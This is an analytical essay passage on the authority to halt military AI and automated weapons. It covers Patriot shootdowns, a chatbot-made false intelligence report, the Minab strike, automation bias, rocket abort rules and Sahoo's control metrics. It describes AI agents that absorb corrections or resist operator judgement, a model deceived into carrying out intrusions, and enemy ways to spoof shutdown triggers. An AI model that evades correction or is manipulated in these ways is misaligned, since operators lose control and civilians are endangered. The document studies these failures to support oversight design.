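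The law of war already places duties on commanders and operators. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Commanders can also be held criminally responsible for failing to prevent subordinates' crimes that they should have known about, and it would be odd to punish them for attacks they had no power to stop.

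That argument establishes that somebody close to the attack must be able to cancel it, but such people often judge badly. Robert Work, a former deputy defense secretary, argued in 2021 that misidentification led to about half of the US-caused civilian casualties examined in one analysis of Afghanistan, according to The Western Journal's *More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons*. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending towards them.

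### How the authority reaches an operator

Rules of engagement are orders that set when and how military units may use force. In the US system, the defense secretary approves standing rules for all forces. Subordinate commanders may tighten these rules but need permission to loosen them. Every unit commander keeps the right and duty to defend the unit.

In air defence, a senior commander responsible for an area sets a "weapons control status". Under "weapons free", crews may fire at any aircraft they have not identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at aircraft they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a direct order. A battalion passes the status to its batteries, and an operator at a console applies it to each tracked object.

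Orders to stop firing travel the same way, and their wording matters. In US Army air-defence doctrine, "cease fire" tells a crew to launch nothing more at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, and it also tells the crew to destroy missiles in flight if the weapon allows it. If an officer says "cease fire" but means "hold fire", a missile already in flight may destroy a friendly aircraft.

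In field artillery, permission to fire comes down through the ranks, but anyone on the gun line who sees danger may call "check firing", and the crews stop at once. A pause in a barrage usually does little harm, but a pause could be much more dangerous for an air-defence battery under attack, which could hardly give every soldier nearby the same right.

These rules mostly cover the use of force, which is different from turning off software. An operator with clear authority to break off an engagement may have no authority to disable automatic firing or take a target-ranking model off the network. A complete delegation would list the functions an operator may switch off alone and name the person who may order them back on. It would also have to cover an operator who loses contact with headquarters, since the communications link and the weapon can easily malfunction at the same time.

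Officials often describe the arrangement as having a human "in the loop". Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, told reporters in 2021, "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop" (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). By 2024 the Pentagon's AI chief, Craig Martell, doubted that a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision.

DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, wants the department to drop the phrase "in the loop", because its meaning depends on which task the loop covers. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, but is only watching it if the task is keeping distance from the car ahead. The phrase also sets no minimum for the quality of the person's involvement, so an operator who approves a thousand targets without reading them still counts as in the loop. DiNapoli prefers a standard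 of "meaningful human control", which the department would build into several stages of a system's development and use.

### What makes the power real

An operator needs a display that shows what the system is doing and what it will do next. A weapon's display needs to show whether the weapon will fire by itself. Decision-support software needs to show where a recommendation came from and how old the underlying information is.

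The deactivation procedure has to work on the real equipment, even when the crew is tired and the radio link is bad. Crews should time it. If an interceptor reaches its target 30 seconds after launch and the crew needs 40 seconds to call it off, they cannot stop that engagement.

A US Navy accident shows how quickly the time to decide can run out. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at two returning US Super Hornets in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target and the other passed one or two plane lengths behind the second aircraft, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. A military lawyer noticed friendly markings on a track that others had taken for a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us."

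The battle watch captain gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes, according to the investigation quoted in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*. An instant order might have come too late for the first two jets, but the ship had also marked a third as a possible threat. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the investigators blamed the commanding officer's "low situational awareness" and called his decision to engage "neither reasonable nor prudent". The people involved, rather than an AI, lost track of what was in the air, even though they had the authority to stop and a choice of recognised orders for doing so.

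Operators also need protection when they stop a system that was working. Article 99 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice sets a maximum penalty of death for anyone who endangers a unit through neglect in the presence of the enemy. A prosecutor would need to prove more than a reasonable mistake, but an operator who shuts down a base's defences may still fear prosecution.

An analyst who fears punishment may weigh the personal consequences of a decision instead of the consequences for the mission. In the earlier example of the language model that ranks targets, a missed stop was treated as 20 times as bad as a false one, which gave a threshold of about 5%. If the analyst expects ten times as much trouble for a false stop as for going along with everyone else, the analyst's own threshold is 10/11, or about 91%.

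Civil aviation offers a partial remedy. American pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a scheme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The armed forces could similarly protect people who stop a system in good faith, as long as the protection excluded sabotage.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that finds objects by radar, classifies them and can launch interceptors automatically or on an operator's command. During the invasion of Iraq it shot down two friendly aircraft in eleven days.

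On March 23, 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, apparently heading for the battery. The system sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

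The crew could have waited, and the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) concluded that the computer would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered weapons from around the world instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew relied on a neighbouring unit's radio and saw less of the air picture. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably also failed.

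Soon afterwards, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot mistook it for an enemy radar and fired a missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody.

On April 2 the system falsely reported an incoming ballistic missile near Karbala. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the launchers were on standby and an officer ordered them to "ready", intending to prepare them without firing. The system was in automatic mode, so once the launchers were ready it fired two interceptors. They hit a Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The crew could have prevented the launch by leaving the launchers on standby or switching to manual firing, but they needed to know which mode the system was in.

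The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report published in 2005. It credited the system with successfully engaging nine enemy ballistic missiles. It also found that Patriot identified friendly aircraft poorly, that its batteries communicated poorly with each other, and that its largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than this war. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, supported by new software, displays and training.

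Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, more than 4,000 for every ballistic missile. Suppose Patriot recognised all nine missiles and mistook only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a threat. It would raise about four false alarms, so the probability that any given alarm was false would be

4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

In the earlier example of a battery in mid-attack, a false stop does 20 units of harm and a missed stop does 5, so the threshold for stopping is 80% and the crew should fire. When the sky is quiet, a false stop does only 1 unit of harm and a missed stop still does 5, so the threshold is about 17% and the crew should hold fire. The crew near Kuwait had been told to trust a machine that was right most of the time, which is poor advice when most objects overhead are friendly.

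Both crews had the legal authority to stop. The first lacked time and information about the wider situation, and the second probably misunderstood the state of its own weapon. These failures arose from the conditions in which the crews had to use their authority, so they support the commanders' view only where an army is willing to give crews the time and information they need.

### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

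In spring 2026, an intelligence report claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme circulated across the US military. The claim was false, and an analyst had produced it with a chatbot, according to the CNN investigation *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). Four anonymous sources described the episode. The Pentagon and the special operations command concerned did not respond to requests for comment, so there is no official account to compare with theirs.

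The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that the chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the conclusion into the standard format and sent it out. It is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, and CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

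According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders prepared to board, and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked more closely at the report, discovered how the analyst had written it and called off the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war", but that is one person's judgement of what China would have done.

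People in the chain of command did stop this operation in time, but they had two advantages that the Patriot crews lacked. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers only 90 nautical miles in six hours, so they lost little by checking. They could also trace the claim back to its sources, although the standard format had made them less likely to do so because it made a chatbot's guess look the same as an experienced analyst's report.

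The officials' decision to cancel a boarding was separate from any decision to take the chatbot away from analysts. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, and the services have no common guidelines for catching them. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the chatbot was not designed for targeting and that the analyst probably should not have used it this way, according to an article carried by The Western Journal. No one had authorised it as a targeting system, so no officer had an obvious duty to watch it for faults.

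### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. UN investigators counted 157 dead, about 123 of them children. In a July letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), senators cited reports of at least 175 dead.

Sources outside the Pentagon have established much of what happened. Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, a missile Iran does not possess. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval installation and had once been inside its perimeter, but that a wall separated them by 2016. The school also had its own website. A UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe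 that the strike was a war crime. The White House said the body behind the mission had accomplished nothing for human rights.

AI's role is less certain. Central Command used Maven in the campaign, and its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has said humans kept the final decision on what to strike. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that the public evidence does not establish that software independently chose the school.

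Officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg gave the fullest account of the internal investigation. They said an analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as military. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software.

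If both accounts are right, the staff were waiting for a warning that the software's maker had never taken responsibility for providing, and nobody clearly held the power of detection. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that Maven helped cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, and that no member of the Pentagon's teams for limiting civilian harm reviewed the site.

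The evidence for stronger claims about Maven is thinner. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the site. Even if it did, the record it used already listed the school as a military target. David Petraeus, a former head of Central Command, said only that he believes a human made the final decision. Former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the original Project Maven, sees no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. He added that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

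The official report might settle some of this. Officials described it as nearly complete for months, yet Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterms at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The military had still given no official cause by November 22, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026). Publishing the report may not end the argument. Just Security explains that a military administrative investigation is not a criminal one, and that signals from commanders can shape what its investigators examine.

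The Minab strike is a difficult case for the view that the people on the spot know best, because nobody firing a Tomahawk can see the target. The crew receive coordinates, and a missile that flies to those coordinates is working properly. An analyst had the best information, but the analyst's note never reached anyone with authority to cancel the strike.

In 1999, before AI entered targeting, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA mistook it for a Yugoslav military supply office. George Tenet, the agency's director, told Congress that an intelligence officer had doubted the target and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. A right to halt a strike would have to extend to people like that officer, who are often outside the operation's chain of command.

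### Deference to the machine

Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily "automation bias". It takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows bad advice, as the analyst did with the Chinese ship. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, as officials said some of the staff did before Minab.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flight task, half of them with a computer aid that was reliable but imperfect. When the aid failed to announce an event, its users responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who monitored the instruments without an aid. When the instruments contradicted the aid's recommendation, users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time.

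The effect also appears when the decision is whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed images to more than 500 people and asked them to tell enemies from civilians and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Most participants changed their answer when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from roughly 70% to roughly 50%, about the level of chance.

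Experience with AI seems to affect how much people rely on it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with help from a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least knowledge of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew more. This fits what CNN's sources said, as reported in Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*. They complained that younger analysts are used to these tools and question them too little.

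These participants were students and members of the public, and none of them risked a court martial or a missile attack. Trained operators may do better, but they also work longer shifts with a commander waiting for their answer, so the laboratory figures could be too high or too low for them.

Even an alert operator may lack the time to check. Witnesses told Congress on September 16, 2026, that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The number of targets on the first day in Iran supports them. Giving each of 1,000 targets a fresh half-hour review would take 500 hours of work, or about 42 people on 12-hour shifts. Planners could have done much of this review before the war began, but only with enough people and an order to do it.

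### Training, displays and pace

Supporters of operator control reply that armies can train people to defer less to machines. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 students run a simulated industrial process with a computer that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the computer fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, but this did not guarantee that they would catch a wrong diagnosis. Skitka and colleagues (2000) found that people made fewer such errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or accuracy. Legal responsibility might therefore improve a commander's judgement, provided that it covers accuracy and not only speed.

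Display designers can help as well. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people on a nutrition task with an AI adviser that was sometimes wrong. People accepted bad advice less often when they had to commit to their own answer first, or wait before seeing the AI's, than when they were shown an explanation. They liked those designs least, so staff at a headquarters would be tempted to switch them off when in a hurry.

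A simple improvement to targeting would be to print the date of the last human review beside each target. After Minab, Palantir instead added tools to Maven that automatically re-examine the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the tools told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. The tools may prevent another strike based on an old record, but staff who expected the first version of Maven to warn them could easily rely on the new one in the same way.

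Commanders could measure that reliance. Airport scanners sometimes add a false image of a weapon to the scan of a bag to test whether the screener notices. Commanders could test targeting staff in the same way by planting errors in a target list, such as a known school labelled as a military site, and having a supervisor remove them before anyone approved the list. If reviewers caught 12 of 20 planted errors, the commander would know that they had missed 40% and could add a second check. A second reviewer with the same record would reduce the share missed to 16% if the two worked independently, which they would not if both trusted the same screen.

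A simpler way to allow more time for each check is to strike fewer targets. Twenty reviewers on 12-hour shifts can give 480 targets half an hour each, and a commander could limit the day's list to that number. According to Bloomberg's sources, however, there was less time to check targets before Minab because the administration had ordered an overwhelming assault. A commander who has the authority to stop any single strike, but not to slow the campaign, will have to approve most strikes unchecked.

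## The view that the conditions should be fixed before deployment

A commander who can't check 1,000 targets in a day has even less chance of judging a machine that acts several times a second. Some researchers conclude that people should decide before the mission when a system must stop. Somebody would write down the conditions, somebody outside the mission would approve them, and a mechanism would stop the system when they were met, without waiting for an order.

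### Why decide early

If a software agent takes 300 small actions a minute and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice that something looks wrong, the agent will have taken another 50 actions by then. The commander is responsible for those actions despite not having decided on them. Burak Oktenli, who studies the control of autonomous systems, argues in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, that anything a system finishes before a human can intervene was in practice "taken without authority".

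Harmless steps can add up to a harmful result, so a faster supervisor would not solve the problem. Moving closer, scanning a network and opening a file may each be permissible but together amount to an attack. A rule written beforehand can cover the whole sequence, for instance by capping the total.

Oktenli wants each action to be checked outside the AI model, ideally by hardware that the system cannot control. He cites Anthropic's disclosure in November 2025 that state-linked attackers had persuaded its model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into about 30 organisations. Such deception is much less likely to defeat a separate lock that only tests for a valid authorisation. The system would also pause for a fixed time before any high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrived. How much it could do alone would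 depend on the target. For example, it might gather more sensor data freely but need a person's approval to strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

An operator who fears a court martial for a mistaken shutdown is also safer if a condition written in advance required the shutdown. Lawyers can read the condition before anyone is under fire, and investigators can later compare it with the log.

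Oktenli's preference for inaction suits a planned strike better than it suits the air-defence battery in the earlier example, which would let missiles through while it waited for permission. Fixing the conditions before deployment also leaves open who should set them. A mechanism then replaces the authorising authority, so whoever writes the conditions holds most of the power.

### How a rocket range does it

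For decades, US launch ranges have decided before launch which conditions would require ending a rocket's flight. A large rocket carries hundreds of tonnes of propellant, and if it turns towards a town there may be only seconds to act. It therefore has a flight termination system that can end its powered flight, often by breaking open its tanks with explosive charges.

Traditionally, a safety officer on the ground watches a map showing where the rocket would land if its engines stopped at that moment. Before launch, analysts draw destruct lines on the map, allowing for wind, scattered debris and the officer's reaction time. If the predicted landing point crosses a line, the officer sends a radio command to destroy the rocket.

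The lines depend on where the rocket could land, so the officer does not have to diagnose a fault, and the range avoids most of the difficulty of defining "malfunction". The officer must destroy a rocket that is working perfectly if it is heading for a town, but may let one with a failing engine fly on over empty sea.

Analysts also calculate the shortest time in which a rocket could leave its normal path and endanger people. If tracking fails and does not return within that time, the flight has to end. *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021), civil guidance from the FAA, the US regulator of commercial launches, also covers aborting a flight before the safety system itself fails. A comparable rule for a drone would turn it back before it flew out of range of its recall signal.

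Onboard software has taken over the officer's decision. In February 2017 a SpaceX Falcon 9 became the first rocket to leave Florida with such software as its primary safety system. The computer takes the rocket's position and speed from satellite navigation and motion sensors, predicts where it would land, and triggers the termination system if the result breaks a stored rule. Vandenberg Space Force Base's *Flight Termination System* lists a memo that required launch companies on both the Florida and California ranges to switch to autonomous systems by October 1, 2025. The memo gives resilience, cost and capacity as reasons, so slow human reactions were not the only reason for the switch.

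To start writing the rules, the launch company describes the rocket's planned path and how the rocket might fail. The company and the range's safety office then adapt the general requirements to that rocket. Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the Space Force that oversees launches, requires the Space Launch Delta commander, who runs the range, to approve any adapted requirements that affect public safety. Another volume of the Space Systems Command manual makes that commander the default authority for waiving requirements, and nobody lower down may waive them unless the manual makes an exception.

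Engineers put the approved limits into a file called the mission data load, which the onboard software reads. The company or the range drafts the file, depending on the launch. It then goes through validation, for which Vandenberg Space Force Base supplies test cases. The base also gives companies a comparison of known deficiencies across releases of the core safety software. In Florida, Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Safety Software Management* (2023) sets a uniform process for validating safety software before operational use. The company's engineers load the finished file onto the rocket, and safety staff follow the flight on their own display.

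A mission manager eager to launch a satellite cannot widen a limit on the morning of the launch. The separation between those who want the launch and those who set its limits is imperfect, because the range commander also has reason to want frequent launches. But it is clearer than in most military AI, where the commander who needs the system often sets its limits too.

Fixed rules have caused working rockets to be destroyed. In May 2017, safety officials ended the first flight of Rocket Lab's Electron after losing data from it. The company blamed a contractor's wrongly configured ground equipment and said the rocket had been flying normally. In March 2024, the onboard system of Japan's Kairos rocket destroyed it about five seconds after launch. Its maker, Space One, found no fault in the hardware. Engineers had overestimated the first stage's thrust, so the rocket fell outside its limits.

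A rocket range can accept such losses. If a missed stop over a city would do 1,000 times as much harm as a false one, the stopping rule gives a probability threshold of 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. Few military systems have such a large difference between the two harms throughout a mission. Rocket designers also have an acceptable safe state, wreckage in an empty sea, and they don't usually face an enemy trying to set off the charges.

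### Mines that expire

The 1996 mine protocol, Amended Protocol II, sets its condition even further in advance. Under the limits given earlier, if 10,000 mines are scattered, at most 1,000 may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and at most 10 may still work after 120 days.

The 120-day limit relies on a battery that runs down, or a similar part, as a backup to the self-destruct mechanism. The backup has to disable 99% of the mines whose self-destruct mechanism has failed. Severe cold might disrupt the timers and also make the batteries drain more slowly. More mines would then stay active than expected from separate tests of the two parts.

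Proving compliance takes a large test. If one mine in 1,000 survives on average, the chance that none of *n* mines survives is 0.999^*n*. A manufacturer who wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower needs that chance to fall below 5%, so

*n* > ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

Testing the mines would mean leaving about 3,000 of them for 120 days and finding none still active. A mine's design stays the same for years, so one test can cover a whole production run. An AI model may change every few months, and each change would call the old result into question.

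States required self-destruct timers by treaty and designers build them into mines, but a timer limits only how long a mine is dangerous. Until the timer runs out, the mine reacts to a child's foot just as it does to a soldier's. Most states have since joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they self-destruct, so they evidently did not think a timer was enough.

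### Six ways to lose control of an agent

A clock can check a mine's age, but no simple instrument can check whether an AI agent has understood an order. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, proposes measurements for agents that take instructions in ordinary language, make plans and use software tools. The paper came out in March 2026 and describes six failures:

- **Interpretive divergence.** The agent understands an order differently from the person who gave it, perhaps because an enemy has planted a false report.
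- **Correction absorption.** The agent accepts a correction, then replans so that its behaviour hardly changes.
- **Belief resistance.** The agent trusts the evidence it has gathered over the operator's assessment.
- **Commitment irreversibility.** Small, permitted actions add up to something that nobody can undo.
- **State divergence.** During a long mission, the operator's picture of what the agent is doing goes out of date.
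- **Cascade severance.** One agent in a swarm behaves oddly and its neighbours become defensive. They then look odd to the others, and the whole group drifts out of control.

Each failure has its own measurement. For interpretation, military operators write *N* test instructions and record what they mean by each. Evaluators then score the distance *d* between the intended meaning and the agent's interpretation, from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for a complete mismatch. The interpretive alignment score is

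IAS = 1 − (1/*N*) × Σ *d*(intended meaning, actual interpretation)

The correction impact ratio compares the change in behaviour with the change the operator wanted:

CIR = actual change / intended change

If an operator tells a drone to turn 50 degrees and it turns 20, the ratio of the actual turn to the ordered turn is 0.4. Before deployment, Sahoo would require a ratio of at least 0.9 for large corrections, such as aborting a mission, and at least 0.6 for moderate ones.

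The epistemic divergence index (EDI) is the largest gap between the agent's confidence and the operator's on any important question. If the agent is 90% sure that a shed contains a missile launcher and the operator is 30% sure, the gap is 0.6.

Every action gets an irreversibility score from 0 (reading a database) to 1 (sending an order to release a weapon). The agent keeps a running total, *I_C*, and must ask for new permission when the total reaches the budget the commander has set, *I_B*. A swarm also has a shared budget, so that many small permitted actions cannot add up unnoticed.

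Synchronisation freshness (SF) is the time since an operator last confirmed the agent's account of what it was doing. The swarm coherence score (SCS) is the share of agents that respond to test commands and behave in line with their last confirmed orders.

Sahoo converts all six measurements into scores on which 1 means full control.

| Failure | Score | Alert below |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive divergence | IAS | 0.7 |
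| Correction absorption | CIR / target, at most 1 | 0.6 |
| Belief resistance | 1 − EDI / maximum EDI, at least 0 | 0.6 |
| Commitment irreversibility | 1 − *I_C* / *I_B*, at least 0 | 0.3 |
| State divergence | 1 − SF / maximum SF, at least 0 | 0.5 |
| Cascade severance | SCS | 0.7 |

The control quality score (CQS) is the lowest of the six, so five good scores cannot hide a bad one.

### Graded responses and five institutions

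The CQS determines how much freedom the agent keeps. Above 0.8 it carries on normally, and from 0.6 to 0.8 its operators check it more often. Between 0.4 and 0.6 it may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4 it may only protect itself and hold position, and it needs permission for each action. Below 0.2 it enters a safe state chosen in advance, such as returning to base or powering down. A layer outside the agent enforces these limits and, below 0.4, removes tools from the agent's reach.

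Operators also occasionally send probes, small corrections that look like routine commands. An agent that ignores a request to shift a minor sensor may soon ignore a more important one. If one of the agent's beliefs came from a compromised source, the operator can reset that belief and have the agent rebuild its assessment from approved sources.

Sahoo divides the work among five institutions. Developers build the measurements and the external limits. Procurement agencies run the tests before purchase and set the pass marks. Commanders set the irreversibility budget, watch the scores and issue probes. National regulators set minimum standards, audit the tests and oversee a review whenever the score falls below 0.6. International bodies develop norms, help verify treaties and receive anonymised incident reports.

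The authority to define the trigger is therefore split between several offices, mostly outside the mission. The budget is an exception, because the commander who wants the mission to succeed also decides how much irreversible action the agent may take. A launch team, by contrast, is bound by the approval of a separate range commander.

Nobody has reported a test of the framework, and Sahoo accepts that the measurements still need calibrating against real systems. Sahoo offers a worked scenario in which eight surveillance drones watch a river crossing. The mission starts with a CQS of 0.92. After 23 minutes an enemy feeds in false sensor data, three drones treat it as real, and the score drops to 0.64. The commander tells the drones to ignore the supposed target, but one shifts only 40% of its sensor time away from it. At minute 28 the score is 0.58, and all the drones may take only reversible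 actions. A belief reset raises the score to 0.71 by minute 33, and it reaches 0.86 at minute 45.

The arithmetic is not quite consistent. At the start, a CIR of 0.92 produces a score of 0.92, which implies a target of 1, but at minute 28 a CIR of 0.4 produces a score of 0.67, which implies a target of 0.6. With a target of 1 throughout, the CQS at minute 28 would have been 0.40, on the edge of the level at which the drones can do little except hold position.

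The CQS can't be higher than its lowest component, and at minute 33 the irreversibility score is 0.71. Assuming all the drones have the same score, each has used 1.45 of its budget of 5, and used budget isn't restored automatically. For the CQS to recover to 0.86, the commander would have had to clear the used amount or raise the budget to more than 10, and the scenario mentions neither. The framework allows commanders to replenish a budget, so a commander in a hurry could raise the CQS simply by permitting more irreversible action.

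These may be minor errors in an illustrative example, but they show how strongly the result depends on a few constants. The hardest choice may be the distance *d* between two meanings, which Sahoo leaves for later work.

### Four ways to get a stop wrong

Engineers of aircraft and other safety-critical equipment use System-Theoretic Process Analysis to find bad rules before anyone follows them. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to AI. It treats accidents as failures of control, because a system can become dangerous even when every part works as its designers intended. The standard handbook, by Nancy Leveson and John Thomas, lists four ways a command can be unsafe: a controller fails to give it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or keeps it in force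 for too long or not long enough.

Designers who worry about a runaway weapon tend to concentrate on the risk that a stop command never arrives. This can happen if the command depends on the same processor as the faulty software. A boundary rule that stops a munition when it leaves its assigned valley won't prevent it from attacking a wedding there.

The Kairos launch is an example of a stop that did harm. The same mistake in an air-defence battery during an attack could lead to deaths as well as the loss of hardware.

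A shutdown can take effect late even after the software has acted. During SpaceX's first full Starship test flight in April 2023, the onboard destruct system fired its charges, but Elon Musk said that the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up. The order of the steps in a shutdown also matters. If a procedure switches off an air-defence battery's aircraft-identification software before its automatic firing, the battery will fire with less information until the second step is complete.

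People easily forget how long a stop should last because they tend to think of it as a single event. If a drone pauses only while it is receiving a stop signal, it may resume its attack when a hill blocks the signal. An air-defence battery that waits for a manual restart after a false alarm may still be off when the next missiles arrive.

The analyst has to write down the circumstances as well as the command, because they determine whether it is safe for the software to stop the battery. For example, it is hazardous for the software to stop the battery while missiles are approaching and no neighbouring battery can cover the base. Designers can turn that hazard into a requirement, such as falling back to manual firing when no other battery can provide cover.

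This is a good way to find gaps in a rule, but it can't identify circumstances that nobody involved has imagined. Barrett and colleagues also study only a simple control system in operation. They leave systems with several AI agents, or with control shared between humans and AI, to later research, and many military systems are of one of these kinds.

### Imitating the trigger

The main objection to fixing the shutdown condition in advance is that an enemy who learns it can try to create it. This applies even if the rule is sensible and the software carries it out perfectly. A human commander might notice that a suspicious number of drones had developed faults just before an assault, whereas software applying a simple threshold would count those faults like any others.

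Sahoo calls this "denial-of-governance" and describes three forms. An enemy could feed in odd data to lower the control score. It could fake evidence that a working sensor was compromised, so that operators reset correct beliefs. Or it could make healthy drones in a swarm look abnormal, so that the swarm's own safeguards isolate them.

Taking the lowest of six scores makes the attacker's work easier, because damaging one score is enough. It also raises the rate of ordinary false alarms. If each score had a 2% chance per mission of wrongly falling below its limit, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be

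1 − 0.98^6 ≈ 11%

An enemy could carry out some attacks without knowing the scores. The drones in the river scenario must check in with their operator every 15 minutes, and any drone that misses a check-in may take only reversible actions. An enemy could stop an armed version from striking by jamming its radio during a single check-in.

Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret, varying them at random within approved ranges, and including these attacks in tests before purchase. Testing seems worthwhile in any case. The thresholds may not stay secret, since an enemy can jam a few drones and see which ones turn back. Random thresholds would make that experiment less useful, but a drone's own operators would also find it harder to predict when it would stop.

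### When permissions come back

An enemy may gain even more from controlling when a stop ends. In a second article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli describes a loitering munition that a commander has approved for attacks within set limits. When its radio link drops, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and smoke and decoys confuse its sensors, the software correctly withdraws its permission to attack. Then one clean position update arrives, or the link returns for a moment. If the designers simply reversed the rule for withdrawing permission to decide when to restore it, that one good signal restores full permission, even though the sensors may still be detecting a decoy.

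An enemy could exploit this with little effort by jamming in pulses. Intermittent interference can be harder to locate than continuous jamming, and timing the gaps gives the enemy some control over when the munition may fire. Near a threshold, the munition might repeatedly gain and lose permission to attack, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping".

He proposes that a weapon should lose permissions immediately but regain them slowly. Household thermostats use a similar principle, called hysteresis. The heating comes on at 19 degrees and goes off at 21, so it doesn't keep switching on and off around 20.

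Suppose a jammed sensor takes one reading a second, and one reading in 20 looks clean by chance. Over 30 seconds, the probability of at least one clean reading is

1 − 0.95^30 ≈ 79%

A weapon that needs only one clean reading will therefore probably regain its permission while the jamming continues. If it needs five in a row, the probability falls below one in 100,000. This requirement protects well against clean readings that occur by chance, but much less well against an enemy who can switch the jammer off for five seconds, and a longer wait helps only until the enemy learns its length.

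For that reason, Oktenli requires more than waiting. Depending on the mission, the weapon might need evidence that persists, confirmation from an independent source, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these. When fresh input is required, a clean signal cannot restore the permission by itself, and a person makes the decision again.

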